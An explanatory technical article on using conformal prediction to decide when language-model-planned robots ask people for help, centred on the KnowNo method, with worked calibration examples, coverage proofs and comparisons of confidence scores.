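# Conformal prediction for deciding when language-model-planned robots ask for help

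## When a robot planning with a language model should ask

A person in an office kitchen tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot plans with a language model, a program that predicts text, and it has to turn the instruction into one movement. If it picks the metal bowl, it may damage the microwave or start a fire. It could ask which bowl the person means, which would take the person a few seconds to answer. But a robot that asked before every movement would be of little use, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

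Some of these rules are based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a rate chosen in advance. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) at Princeton University and Google DeepMind applied the method to robots that plan in language, as far as they knew for the first time. They called their system KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". The example of the two bowls comes from their paper.

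### How the planner picks an action, and why it errs

A language-model planner turns an instruction and a text description of the scene into the robot's next action. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built an early one, SayCan, at Google for a mobile robot in a kitchen. The robot has a set of skills, short routines such as picking up a sponge or going to the table, each described in words. Given the instruction, the language model computes how probable each description is as the next line of a plan. A second model estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, adds its description to the text and repeats the process until the highest-scoring description is "done". Suppose the language model rates one skill at 0.6 and another at 0.3, but the first has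 a 0.1 chance of working and the second has a 0.9 chance. Their products are 0.06 and 0.27, so SayCan prefers the second.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes robots as increasingly using language models for planning as of November 2026. A person states a task in ordinary words, and the model translates it into calls to the robot's skills.

SayCan needs the estimate of success because the language model learned from text and has never observed the physical results of its suggestions. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. The estimate of success can rule out that suggestion, but it helps much less with choosing between the bowls, since the robot can presumably lift either one. The robot picks the bowl with the higher product, however small the difference, because SayCan has no step at which it stops to ask.

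A language model's confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that it gives an option, need not match how often the model is right. Language models also produce fluent, high-scoring text that is false. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, list the forms this takes in robot navigation, including nonexistent objects, wrongly assigned rooms and unsupported assumptions about the building.

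A high score can also reflect the model's bias rather than anything in the room. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below it, so there were four possible readings. The model favoured the Coke and the top drawer so strongly that the robot went ahead without asking. The person did want the Coke in the top drawer, but the robot was right by luck. The researchers attributed the choice to a bias in the model towards top drawers.

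### Three sources of doubt

Some instructions are ambiguous. One example from *SG-CoT* (2026), a planning system that gives the language model a map of objects and their relations, is "Pick up the cup", which is ambiguous if the room holds several cups or none. Ren and colleagues deliberately included such ambiguities in their simulated tests. "A few blocks" could mean two or three, and "next to the green bowl" could mean any of four sides. Even a flawless model should divide its confidence among these meanings, because the wording does not determine which one is intended.

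In other cases the instruction is clear enough, but the model reasons badly. The same researchers used scenes with an apple and a bottle of water on the counter, and the request "it is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" Only the apple can rot, so asking which item the person means wastes their time, and confidently throwing away the water is worse. *Introspective Planning* (2024), which describes a later method that has the model explain its options before scoring them, uses "overasking" for asking when the instruction was clear and "overstepping" for acting with certainty and being wrong.

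The remaining source of doubt is a preference that the user has not stated. Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food onto a blue plate for things a simulated person liked and a green plate for things that person disliked. The instruction was clear, but the text given to the model revealed only some of the preferences. Pear was among the likes and peach among the dislikes, but the text did not cover oranges. General knowledge about food gives a hint, since this person mostly likes healthy things, but the model cannot work out where an orange goes by reasoning alone, and the person can answer in one word.

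Real situations mix these sources, as the bowl example shows. In the conference version of Ren and colleagues' paper, the danger is that the robot chooses the metal bowl because it fails to reason about metal and microwaves. The preprint instead treats the instruction as ambiguous because it does not specify a bowl.

The distinction matters because a better model should make fewer reasoning errors but cannot supply a preference that nobody has expressed. A confidence score does not show which kind of doubt produced it, since an even split between two options looks the same whatever the cause. KnowNo does not distinguish between them, but *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes separate estimates of how clear the task description is, how familiar the task is to the model, and how likely the plan is to succeed.

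Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, would add vagueness to the list. "Clean this table thoroughly" has one meaning, but that meaning has no precise boundary, and they fault KnowNo for overlooking such cases. The criticism seems fair, because a short list of alternatives suits the question "which bowl?" much better than "how clean?".

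### Earlier rules for asking

The simplest rule lets the language model decide. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) gave the model a few worked dialogues and had it end each step of its plan with either "and continue" or "and ask". If it chose to ask, it also wrote the question. In one dialogue, the robot goes to the counter to fetch a drink, asks whether the person has a preference, learns that the person wants something without too much sugar, and picks up the tea. Ren and colleagues later tested a similar but simpler rule, in which the model, also given a few examples, proposes an action and then labels it "Certain" or "Uncertain".

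Neither version lets the user set a target success rate. Someone who wants the robot to be right 95% of the time instead of 80% can only rewrite the examples and see what happens. Ren and colleagues add that the prompt must be written carefully to keep such a robot from relying too much on people.

The other common rule is a cut-off. According to *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024), robots that call on people for support typically compute a confidence score and use it to decide whether to proceed. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a planner that keeps every object whose probability of being the intended one reaches a set level, and treats the target as uncertain if more than one object remains. This is close to KnowNo in form, but the designers choose the level. Sobczak and colleagues combine scores for ambiguity, missing objects and contradictions into one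 risk score between 0 and 1. By default, their robot executes the instruction at 0.30 or below, asks between 0.30 and 0.70, and refuses above 0.70, with separate ceilings on the individual scores. A user can't tell from these thresholds how often the robot will do the right thing.

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) sets its cut-off from data. It queries the language model 15 times about the same command, varying the worked examples and shuffling the list of objects, and treats a wide spread in the answers' meanings as uncertainty. The cut-off is the 80th percentile of the spread for commands known to be clear, so it wrongly flags about one in five clear commands. But the method doesn't establish how many ambiguous commands go unflagged, and a success rate can't be calculated without that figure.

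The language model's confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, so the robot cannot use them directly to meet a target success rate. If they were calibrated, a user who wanted 85% success could have the robot collect options from the highest score downwards until their scores added up to 85%, and ask for help if that took more than one option. When Ren and colleagues tried this on the food-sorting task, a nominal setting of 58% gave correct plans in 76% of trials, and a setting of 75% had the robot asking at 87% of its steps. With an overconfident model, the robot would instead fail more often than the user had agreed to.

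Derner compares recent systems that choose between executing, asking and refusing, and finds that their designers tuned the thresholds or set them by hand rather than deriving them from how serious an error would be.

### What KnowNo sets out to do

Ren and colleagues want a robot to seek enough help to reach a target success rate chosen by the user, but no more than that requires. They call this "uncertainty alignment". Either aim is easy to meet alone, because a robot can succeed as often as its user answers correctly by asking about everything, or avoid using any help by never asking. The right target depends on the job. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) gives the example of a surgical robot, for which a user would tolerate far fewer errors than for a robot tidying a living room.

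Both aims are narrower than they sound. The success rate is a share of scenarios, each consisting of an environment, an instruction and the user's intended goal. A target of 85% therefore applies across many scenarios, and the rate for one particular instruction may be well below it. "Help" means the average number of options the robot shows the person, not the number of interruptions, which is probably what most users would care about. The two usually rise and fall together, but a method could keep its lists short and still interrupt more often than necessary. Ren and colleagues leave minimising interruptions to future work.

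KnowNo pursues both aims by having the planner keep every plausible action, whereas SayCan would keep only the best one. The actions it keeps form the prediction set. Coverage is the share of scenarios in which this set contains the correct action, so at 85% coverage the correct action is missing in about 15 of 100 scenarios. Large sets make high coverage easy to reach, since a set of every possible action always contains the correct one, but they don't help the robot choose what to do. The useful sets are the smallest ones that still reach the chosen coverage.

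Before the robot is deployed, people collect a few hundred scenarios (KnowNo used 400). For each one, the language model writes four candidate actions, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence score. People mark which option is correct. Conformal prediction uses the scores of the correct options to compute a threshold low enough for the correct option to reach it at the chosen rate. When the robot later meets a new scene, the model lists and scores candidate actions in the same way, and those that reach the threshold form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help. In the kitchen, putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and putting the metal bowl in the microwave both reach the threshold, while throwing either bowl into a bin does not, so the robot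 asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

Asking for help lets the robot act correctly whenever the correct action is in its set. If that action is the only one in the set, the robot takes it; otherwise, a person picks it out. As long as people answer correctly and the new scenarios come from the same source as the labelled ones, the robot chooses a wrong action only when the correct one is missing from the set, and the user decides in advance how often that may happen. This holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. If a model often gives the correct action a low score in the labelled scenarios, the threshold is set lower. More candidate actions then get into the set, so the user has to answer more questions when the model is weaker.

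## Listing and scoring candidate actions

KnowNo first turns the robot's situation into a multiple-choice question. A language model can answer with one letter, whose probability is a more usable confidence score than the probability of a whole sentence.

### From the scene to five options

The planner works from text alone. In most of their experiments, Ren and colleagues ran an object detector on the camera image and listed what it found. One office-kitchen prompt describes a counter with closed top and middle drawers and three bins. It then lists the objects on the counter (a Coke, a bottle of unsweetened tea and a Pepsi), followed by the instruction "Put the Coke in the drawer please."

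Before this scene, the prompt gives several examples, each with its own counter, instruction and four lettered actions. One has an orange soda and a Pepsi on the counter and the instruction "Put that drink in the top drawer", and its four actions put either drink in either drawer. The examples don't mark any action as correct. They show the model how to list four actions that differ in what the robot would do and not just in wording. The model then writes four actions for the new scene.

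The system adds the fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and letters them A to E. A second prompt repeats the scene and the instruction, without examples, and asks for the letter of the correct option. Before a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every possible token. KnowNo uses the probabilities of the five letters as confidence scores.

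In Ren and colleagues' example with the two bowls, putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scores 0.44 and putting the metal bowl there scores 0.41. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin scores 0.08 and putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin scores 0.03, which would leave 0.04 for the unlisted option. The bin options therefore score low, while the two microwave options are nearly tied. The gap between the top two options is wider when the task involves a rotten item and the counter holds an apple and a dirty sponge. Composting the apple scores 0.56, and throwing away the sponge is next at 0.20.

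Four actions can't cover everything a person might want, so the fifth option ensures that every scenario has a correct letter. Without it, the model would have to divide all its confidence among the four actions even if they were all wrong, and the people labelling that scenario would have no correct letter to mark. Its drawback is that it doesn't name an action, so when it is the right answer, the person has to supply one.

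### Why letters and not sentences

A more direct score would be the probability of the whole sentence describing the action, which is how SayCan's language model rates its skills. A model computes this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

The score multiplies token probabilities, each at most 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a sentence of 6 tokens scores 0.53 and one of 12 tokens scores 0.28.

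Paraphrases can also lower the score of the likeliest action. In an example adapted from Ren and colleagues, "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" describes the same action as "put the sponge in the top drawer, opening it first", but the model divides its probability between them. If it gives this action 0.6 in total, split evenly between the two wordings, and gives another action 0.4 in a single wording, each wording of the likelier action scores 0.3 and ranks below the other action. One remedy is to sample many sentences and group them by meaning, but this takes many calls to the model. KnowNo instead prompts the model for four different actions at the outset, and the unlisted option covers all remaining meanings.

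Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in simulation, with a robot arm moving coloured blocks and bowls on a table and a target success rate of 85%. Every version generated options the same way and set its threshold by conformal prediction, so only the scores differed. For the sentence scores, the prompt ended with "I will", and the model rated each action as a continuation. One version used the raw product of the token probabilities, and another used perplexity, which averages over the tokens to correct for length. The help rates below are shares of scenarios, with the average number of options in the prediction set in brackets.

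| Type of ambiguity | Letter scores | Raw sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ("receptacle" for a bowl) | 0.18 (1.18) | 0.32 (1.33) | 0.36 (1.35) |
| Spatial ("next to the green bowl") | 0.69 (2.23) | 0.82 (2.50) | 0.88 (2.67) |
| Numeric ("a few blocks") | 0.79 (2.17) | 1.00 (4.06) | 1.00 (4.06) |

In the numeric setting, a robot using sentence scores asked for help every time and offered the person about four of the five options on average. The options also varied most in length in this setting, because "a handful of receptacles" can mean two bowls or three, and naming three takes more words. The raw score is therefore biased towards the smaller number, whatever the user meant.

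Length can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity did no better than the raw product in any of the three settings. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice form also makes the model's confidence more accurate. This seems plausible, since the letter prompt includes all the alternatives, while the sentence prompt has the model rate each action without the others in the prompt.

### Changing the language model

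A language model can also favour certain option letters regardless of the actions they label. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L, the Google model used in their main experiments, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the new model favoured D and E and underrated A and B. If the unlisted option always came last, a model that favours E would overrate it in every scene. Shuffling the options limits this effect because no kind of action consistently gets a favoured letter, although a wrong action can still get one in any given scene.

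In the kitchen scenarios, again with a target of 85%, plan success was 0.87 with both models, but the help rate rose from 0.67 with PaLM-2L to 0.86 with GPT-3.5, and the average prediction set grew from 2.22 options to 2.50. Ren and colleagues did not run GPT-3.5 on the physical robot, so its figures measure whether the model chose the right action, not whether the robot could carry it out.

Plan success held up because calibration sets a lower threshold for a weaker scorer. Suppose a model gives the correct action 0.60 when it is option E but only 0.20 when it is option A. To cover enough of the A cases, the threshold has to fall to about 0.20. A wrong action that scores 0.25 because it is option E then also enters the prediction set, and the robot asks for help that it would not have needed with a better scorer.

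A robot with a better model doesn't necessarily ask for help less often. Ren and colleagues also tried a version of PaLM-2L with extra training in following instructions. Its sets were smaller, averaging 1.86 options, mainly because it produced fewer sets of three or four. But the help rate stayed at 0.67, so users would have been asked for help just as often, with fewer options to choose from on average.

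### Generated options or a fixed list

SayCan chooses from a fixed list of skills, so every option is at least something its designers built the robot to do. But the designers have to foresee every skill, and the list grows quickly when each skill can apply to many objects. A model that writes its own options can respond to unusual requests with a list of only four, but it may name things that aren't there or leave out the action the user wants. In the Coke example, one of the published options puts the can in the bottom drawer, although the scene has only a top and a middle drawer, and no option mentions the middle one. If the user meant the middle drawer, the correct answer is "an option not listed here".

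The multiple-choice format works with either source of options. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for fine-tuning robot planners, also treats a plan as a sequence of multiple-choice questions and keeps every action whose score exceeds a calibrated threshold.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) takes its options from the robot's control policy. The system samples ten movement sequences from the policy, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and has a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) describe the results in words. It then merges identical descriptions and adds a "none of the above" option. The options therefore describe what the robot would probably do, as long as the simulator and the descriptions are accurate.

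The extra option is needed in practice. For 10 of 40 clear instructions in the calibration data for the physical robot, none of the sampled movements put the object where the user wanted it. In such cases, KnowNo's list could well have contained the right action, and the robot would then have tried something it couldn't do.

### When letter probabilities are hidden or misleading

KnowNo needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. These probabilities are also less useful when the model reasons at length before it answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied this in vision-language models answering questions about images. The reasoning usually settles on an answer before the model gives it, so the answer's probability mostly measures agreement with the reasoning. In one example, the model's confidence in a wrong measurement of 3 inches rose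 sharply during its reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities of multiple-choice letters are likewise heavily biased once the reasoning contains "the answer should be: C".

As a result, a robot would ask for help more often. Suppose a reasoning model assigns a probability of 0.99 to its chosen letter in every scenario and is right in 80 of 100. Reaching 85% coverage requires lowering the threshold to the scores that correct actions get when the model chooses wrongly, perhaps 0.003. Many wrong actions have similar scores, so the robot would ask in most scenarios, including many of the 80 where its choice was right.

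One alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. In an example from *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of medical question answering, the model picks the correct option in 17 of 20 samples, which gives that option a confidence score of 0.85 and a nonconformity score, one minus the confidence, of 0.15. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (Yang and Liu, 2025) tested 20 samples per question on six fairly small models. The error rate of the prediction sets stayed within the chosen limit on average. On a general-knowledge benchmark, uncertainty computed from the counts ranked a right answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, against 66% for uncertainty computed from token probabilities. Guessing would give 50%, so neither score was very good.

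Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of a probability. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculated that it takes 9,604 samples to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Conformal prediction can work with far fewer samples because it depends on the ranking of scores, but small samples produce many ties. With ten samples, a score can take only eleven values. Su and colleagues break the ties by also considering how varied the answers to a question are and how close each answer is in meaning to the most common one.

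A harder problem arises when the correct action never appears in the samples. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that it always will. Ren and colleagues queried the model 20 times with varying examples in the prompt, and in some scenarios the correct option never appeared in its answers and so scored zero. If that happens in more than about 15% of the labelled scenarios, a threshold calibrated for 85% coverage falls to zero, every set includes every option, and the robot always asks for help. Sampling also took 20 times as much computation.

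Reasoning also affects repeated sampling, though the evidence is mixed. Welch and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples remained a reliable guide to correctness when models reasoned, and often became a better one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared only the wrong answers from the same two models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of four-option science questions, the chance rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. The findings are compatible because reasoning made errors rarer but the remaining ones more uniform. Uniform errors are a particular concern for a robot, which may treat agreement as a reason not to ask for help. Exam questions also have one right answer, while instructions to a robot can be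 ambiguous, and a model that always assumes the top drawer would give the same answer every time even if the user might mean another drawer.

Scores could also come from the token probabilities of the whole chain of reasoning. In mathematical question answering, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found these better calibrated than the token probabilities of the answer alone, although the difference was within the margin of error in some settings. But a chain of reasoning usually ends in one answer, so this method scores the chosen action and not the other four.

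A designer can also give the scoring to a separate model. KnowNo writes the options and scores them in two separate prompts, so a model with hidden probabilities could write the list and another could supply the letter scores. Yuan and colleagues similarly used Gemini 3 Flash to describe the predicted results and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge them, because the older model exposes its token scores. With this setup, designers must run the labelled scenarios through the same pair of models that the robot will use.

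Yuan and colleagues nevertheless got better results when they ignored the token scores and had the model state a probability for each option. The token scores often favoured one option when two were acceptable, so the prediction sets left out valid choices or the robot asked too often about clear instructions. In their best method, the model lists what the user might mean, gives each meaning a probability, and then rates every option under each meaning. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten sampled movements go to the right. If the model gives a 0.2 chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets roughly 0.2, whereas asking directly for each option's probability would have heavily favoured the right-hand hole.

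That comparison used only 40 test scenarios per task, and stated confidence has done less well elsewhere. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Designers can compare help rates under several scores before choosing one, as long as they use different scenarios from those used to set the threshold.

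## Calibrating the threshold

Whichever confidence scores designers choose, they compute the threshold from labelled scenarios by sorting a list of numbers and picking one entry. Working out which entry gives a chosen success rate takes more care, as does working out what that rate means when they calibrate a robot once and then use it for months.

### From labelled scenarios to a threshold

KnowNo uses what Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call split conformal prediction. The examples that set the threshold stay apart from any that shaped the model. For a robot making a single decision, the procedure has five steps:

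1. Draw N scenarios at random from the setting in which the robot will work. Have the language model write and score the options for each one, exactly as it will in use.
2. Mark the correct option in each scenario.
3. Compute each scenario's nonconformity score, which is one minus the confidence score of the correct option. A high value means that the model gave the right answer little confidence.
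4. Sort these N scores from the smallest up and take the one ranked ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The brackets mean "round up", and 1 − ε is the target success rate. Call this score q̂.
5. In every new scenario, keep each option whose confidence score is at least 1 − q̂. This number is the threshold.

The scores of the wrong options play no part in setting the threshold. They matter only in step 5.

Suppose a builder labels 19 scenarios and gets these nonconformity scores: 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.47, 0.53, 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.79, 0.88 and 0.96. For a target of 80%, ε is 0.2 and the rank is 20 × 0.8 = 16. The 16th smallest score is 0.70, so the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

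In the scene with the two bowls, the plastic bowl scored 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41. Both reach the threshold of 0.30 and nothing else does, so the robot asks. In the scene with the rotten item, composting the apple scored 0.56 and throwing away the sponge 0.20. Only composting the apple reaches the threshold, so the robot does it without asking.

If the user wants 90% instead, the rank rises to 18, q̂ rises to 0.88, and the threshold falls to 0.12. The set now also includes the sponge, so the robot asks for help with an instruction it had handled correctly on its own.

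Nineteen scenarios are too few for a 99% target. The rank is 20 × 0.99 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 scores. By convention, q̂ is then infinite, so every option enters every set and the robot always asks. The rank stays within the list only if N is at least 1/ε − 1, which is 99 scenarios for a 99% target. Even with 99, the threshold is the score from the single worst scenario.

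### Why the rank gives the promised coverage

The guarantee requires the calibration scenarios and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Scenarios drawn independently at random from one kitchen are exchangeable, but scenarios recorded while the kitchen gradually fills with new appliances are not, because later ones tend to differ from earlier ones.

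Let s be the nonconformity score of the correct option in the new scenario. The robot has to act without knowing s, but we can still work out how s is likely to rank among the N calibration scores. Suppose s is added to those scores and no two are equal. Since the order in which the scenarios arose carries no information about their scores, s is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/(N + 1).

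Now let k be the rank from step 4, so that q̂ is the kth smallest calibration score. The correct option enters the prediction set exactly when s is no larger than q̂. If s is below q̂, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than s, so s is among the k smallest of the N + 1 scores. If s is above q̂, at least k calibration scores are smaller, so it is not. Therefore:

P(correct option in the set) = k / (N + 1) = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / (N + 1)

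Rounding up adds at least zero and less than one to the numerator, so the probability is at least 1 − ε and below 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a similar proof. In the example with 19 scores, coverage is exactly 16/20, or 80%. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, the rank is 341 and coverage is 341/401, or 85.04%.

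The formula uses N + 1 to include the new scenario along with the calibration scenarios. A threshold set at the 340th score would cover 85% of the 400 calibration scenarios, but its coverage for a new scenario would be 340/401, slightly under 85%. The difference is tiny here but grows as the calibration set shrinks.

The argument does not depend on how good the language model is, so even a badly calibrated model can reach the target. The upper bound on coverage, however, can fail when scores tie. If a useless model gives all five options 0.20 in every scene, every nonconformity score is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.20. All five options then enter every set, and coverage is 100% whatever target the user chose. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ties can raise coverage above the usual limit by at most the probability that the new score ties with another. A robot that scores options by counting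 repeated answers, where ties are common, may therefore ask for help more often than its target requires.

### A promise for the calibration set in hand

The rank argument treats both the calibration set and the new scenario as random, so the success rate it gives is an average over many possible calibration sets and new scenarios. In practice, a builder draws one calibration set and keeps it. If that set happens to contain too many easy scenarios, the threshold will be too high, and the robot will fall short of its target success rate for as long as it uses that threshold.

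The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so applying it strictly would require a new set for every instruction. *Introspective Planning* calls this potentially too resource-intensive. Labelling one set takes over an hour, which makes it impractical to repeat for each instruction.

The alternative is to work out how far the coverage of a single set can stray. Vovk (2012) did this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) contains a short proof. Replace each nonconformity score by its percentile among all the scores that the setting would ever produce. For independent draws without ties, these percentiles are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true coverage of a calibration set is the percentile of its q̂, so it behaves like the kth smallest of N such random numbers.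 That quantity follows a known distribution:

true coverage ~ Beta(k, N + 1 − k)

The distribution's mean is k/(N + 1), as before. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a builder draws a calibration set that gives low coverage.

With 19 scenarios and a target of 80%, the true coverage follows a Beta(16, 4) distribution. Its standard deviation is about 9 percentage points, and there is a 13% chance that the true coverage is below 70%. This happens exactly when at least 16 of the 19 random percentiles are below 0.70, so its probability is the same as that of getting at least 16 heads in 19 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

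For KnowNo's 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, the uncorrected rank of 341 gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Large misses are therefore unlikely, but the chance of falling at least slightly short is about 48%. Ren and colleagues wanted that chance to be no more than 1%, so they calibrated at a stricter level than the one they promised. Writing ε̂ for the stricter error rate and δ for the acceptable chance of a bad set, their formula is:

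P(correct option in the set, given this calibration set) ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

Here Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value that a Beta(a, b) variable falls below with probability δ, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down". The formula holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The builder adjusts ε̂ until the right-hand side reaches the promised rate.

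If ε̂ = 0.11, then 401 × ε̂ = 44.11, so v is 44 and the distribution is Beta(357, 44). Its 1% point is just above 0.85, as required. The builder therefore uses the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. On average, 340 of the 400 percentiles fall below 0.85, and the chance that 357 or more do is 0.84%. Using the 356th score would raise that chance to 1.25%, which is above the 1% limit. To guarantee 85% coverage with 99% confidence, the builder therefore has to calibrate KnowNo at about 89%.

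The user pays for this confidence in extra questions, but more scenarios reduce the price. For a promise of 85%, the ranks work out as follows:

| Calibration scenarios | Rank for 85% on average | Rank for 85% with 99% confidence | Resulting average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 94 | 93.1% |
| 400 | 341 | 357 | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 851 | 877 | 87.6% |

The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of N, so halving it takes about four times as many scenarios. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound, e^(−2NΔ²), on the chance of falling short by more than Δ. With N = 400 and a 1% chance, Δ is 7.6 points, so the builder would calibrate at nearly 93%. The beta calculation is worth doing because it lowers that level to 89%.

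Guaranteeing a very high success rate requires a large calibration set. Even if q̂ is the largest of the N scores, the chance that coverage falls below a rate c is cᴺ. Keeping that chance under 1% takes at least 29 scenarios for 85% coverage, 90 for 95%, and 459 for 99%. KnowNo's 400 scenarios are therefore too few to guarantee a 99% success rate with 99% confidence, unless the robot asks for help every time.

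The correction also needs a stronger assumption than the rank argument. The rank argument needs only exchangeable cases, but the beta formula behind the correction requires independent draws from one source. Suppose a builder shuffles a fixed set of 20 labelled cases, calibrates on 19 and tests on the last. The cases are exchangeable, and the last one is covered in 80% of shuffles. But once the 19 calibration cases are known, the remaining case is fixed, so coverage is either 0% or 100%.

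Even a coverage guarantee for the particular calibration set is an average over scenarios. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) separates coverage given the calibration set from coverage given the individual input, and KnowNo's correction provides only the first. When inputs practically never repeat, no useful method can guarantee 85% coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a method with such a guarantee does essentially no better than returning every possible answer much of the time.

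A builder can partly achieve this by sorting scenarios into groups and computing a separate threshold for each, as long as the robot can tell which group a new scenario belongs to. However, this leaves much less data for each threshold. Ren and colleagues drew their kitchen instructions evenly from seven types, including plain requests, unsafe requests and requests with an unclear location. Dividing 400 scenarios among seven groups leaves about 57 in each. To promise 85% with 99% confidence in one group, the builder must use the 55th of its 57 scores, which means calibrating at about 95%. The robot's reliability would vary less between groups, but it would ask considerably more questions.

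### Small sets and few questions

Ren and colleagues claim that their sets are the smallest possible as well as reliable. They rely on a theorem by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. Suppose someone knew the true probability that each option is correct, given the scene and the instruction. Of all the rules that reach a coverage of 1 − ε, the one with the smallest average set keeps every option whose true probability is at least some fixed number, the same in every scene. (The theorem also assumes that the probability of the correct option doesn't take exactly that value in a noticeable share of scenes.)

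Adding an option to a set increases its size by one and raises coverage by the option's probability. If a rule keeps an option with probability 0.20 in one scene and leaves out an option with probability 0.30 in an equally common scene, swapping them raises coverage without changing the average set size. When no such swap remains, the rule has a single threshold across scenes.

KnowNo also applies a single threshold, but to the model's scores, so the theorem applies only if those scores equal the true probabilities. Ren and colleagues think this may be a good approximation for models trained on large amounts of text, though some of their own findings count against it, such as GPT-3.5's bias toward the letters D and E and PaLM-2L's toward top drawers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a less strict version, in which the average set size approaches the minimum as the scores approach the true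 probabilities. Coverage doesn't depend on how close the scores are, so KnowNo's guarantee of task success is much stronger than its guarantee of minimal help.

*Introspective Planning* goes further and suggests that robots using this method need the least human intervention. That doesn't follow, even with perfect scores. Consider a robot that receives two kinds of instruction equally often:

- "Bring me a soda", where the person wants the Coke with probability 0.70 and the Sprite with probability 0.30.
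- "Put the block next to the bowl", where the four sides have probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20.

The user wants 80% coverage. A threshold of 0.25 keeps both sodas and the two most likely sides, so coverage is (1.00 + 0.60)/2 = 80%. Another rule fetches the Coke without asking and always offers all four sides, so its coverage is (0.70 + 1.00)/2 = 85%. The help rates below are shares of scenarios.

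| Rule | Options kept for the soda | Options kept for the block | Coverage | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 2 | 2 | 80% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Fetch the Coke, ask about the block | 1 | 4 | 85% | 2.5 | 50% |

The single threshold gives the smallest average set, as the theorem requires, but the robot interrupts the person half as often under the other rule, which also has higher coverage. A user who minds interruptions more than long lists would presumably prefer the other rule.

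The drawback of the second rule is that all its failures happen without a question, as when the robot delivers a Coke to someone who wanted a Sprite. With the single threshold, the robot has always asked before it fails, so the person can see that neither of the two sides of the bowl it offers is right and stop it. Acting on a wrong guess is harmless with sodas but could be dangerous with a metal bowl and a microwave. A method that only minimised questions would tend to make its errors in cases where nobody has a chance to catch them.

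### Collecting and labelling the scenarios

Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 single-step scenarios took about an hour and a half, or 13 to 14 seconds each. Labelling 400 multi-step scenarios, each with a whole sequence of correct actions, took about four hours. At the single-step rate, 1,000 scenarios would take under four hours and lower the calibration level from 89.0% to 87.6%. The extra labelling is more worthwhile the longer the robot will be in use, because it is done once, while the extra questions caused by a higher calibration level continue.

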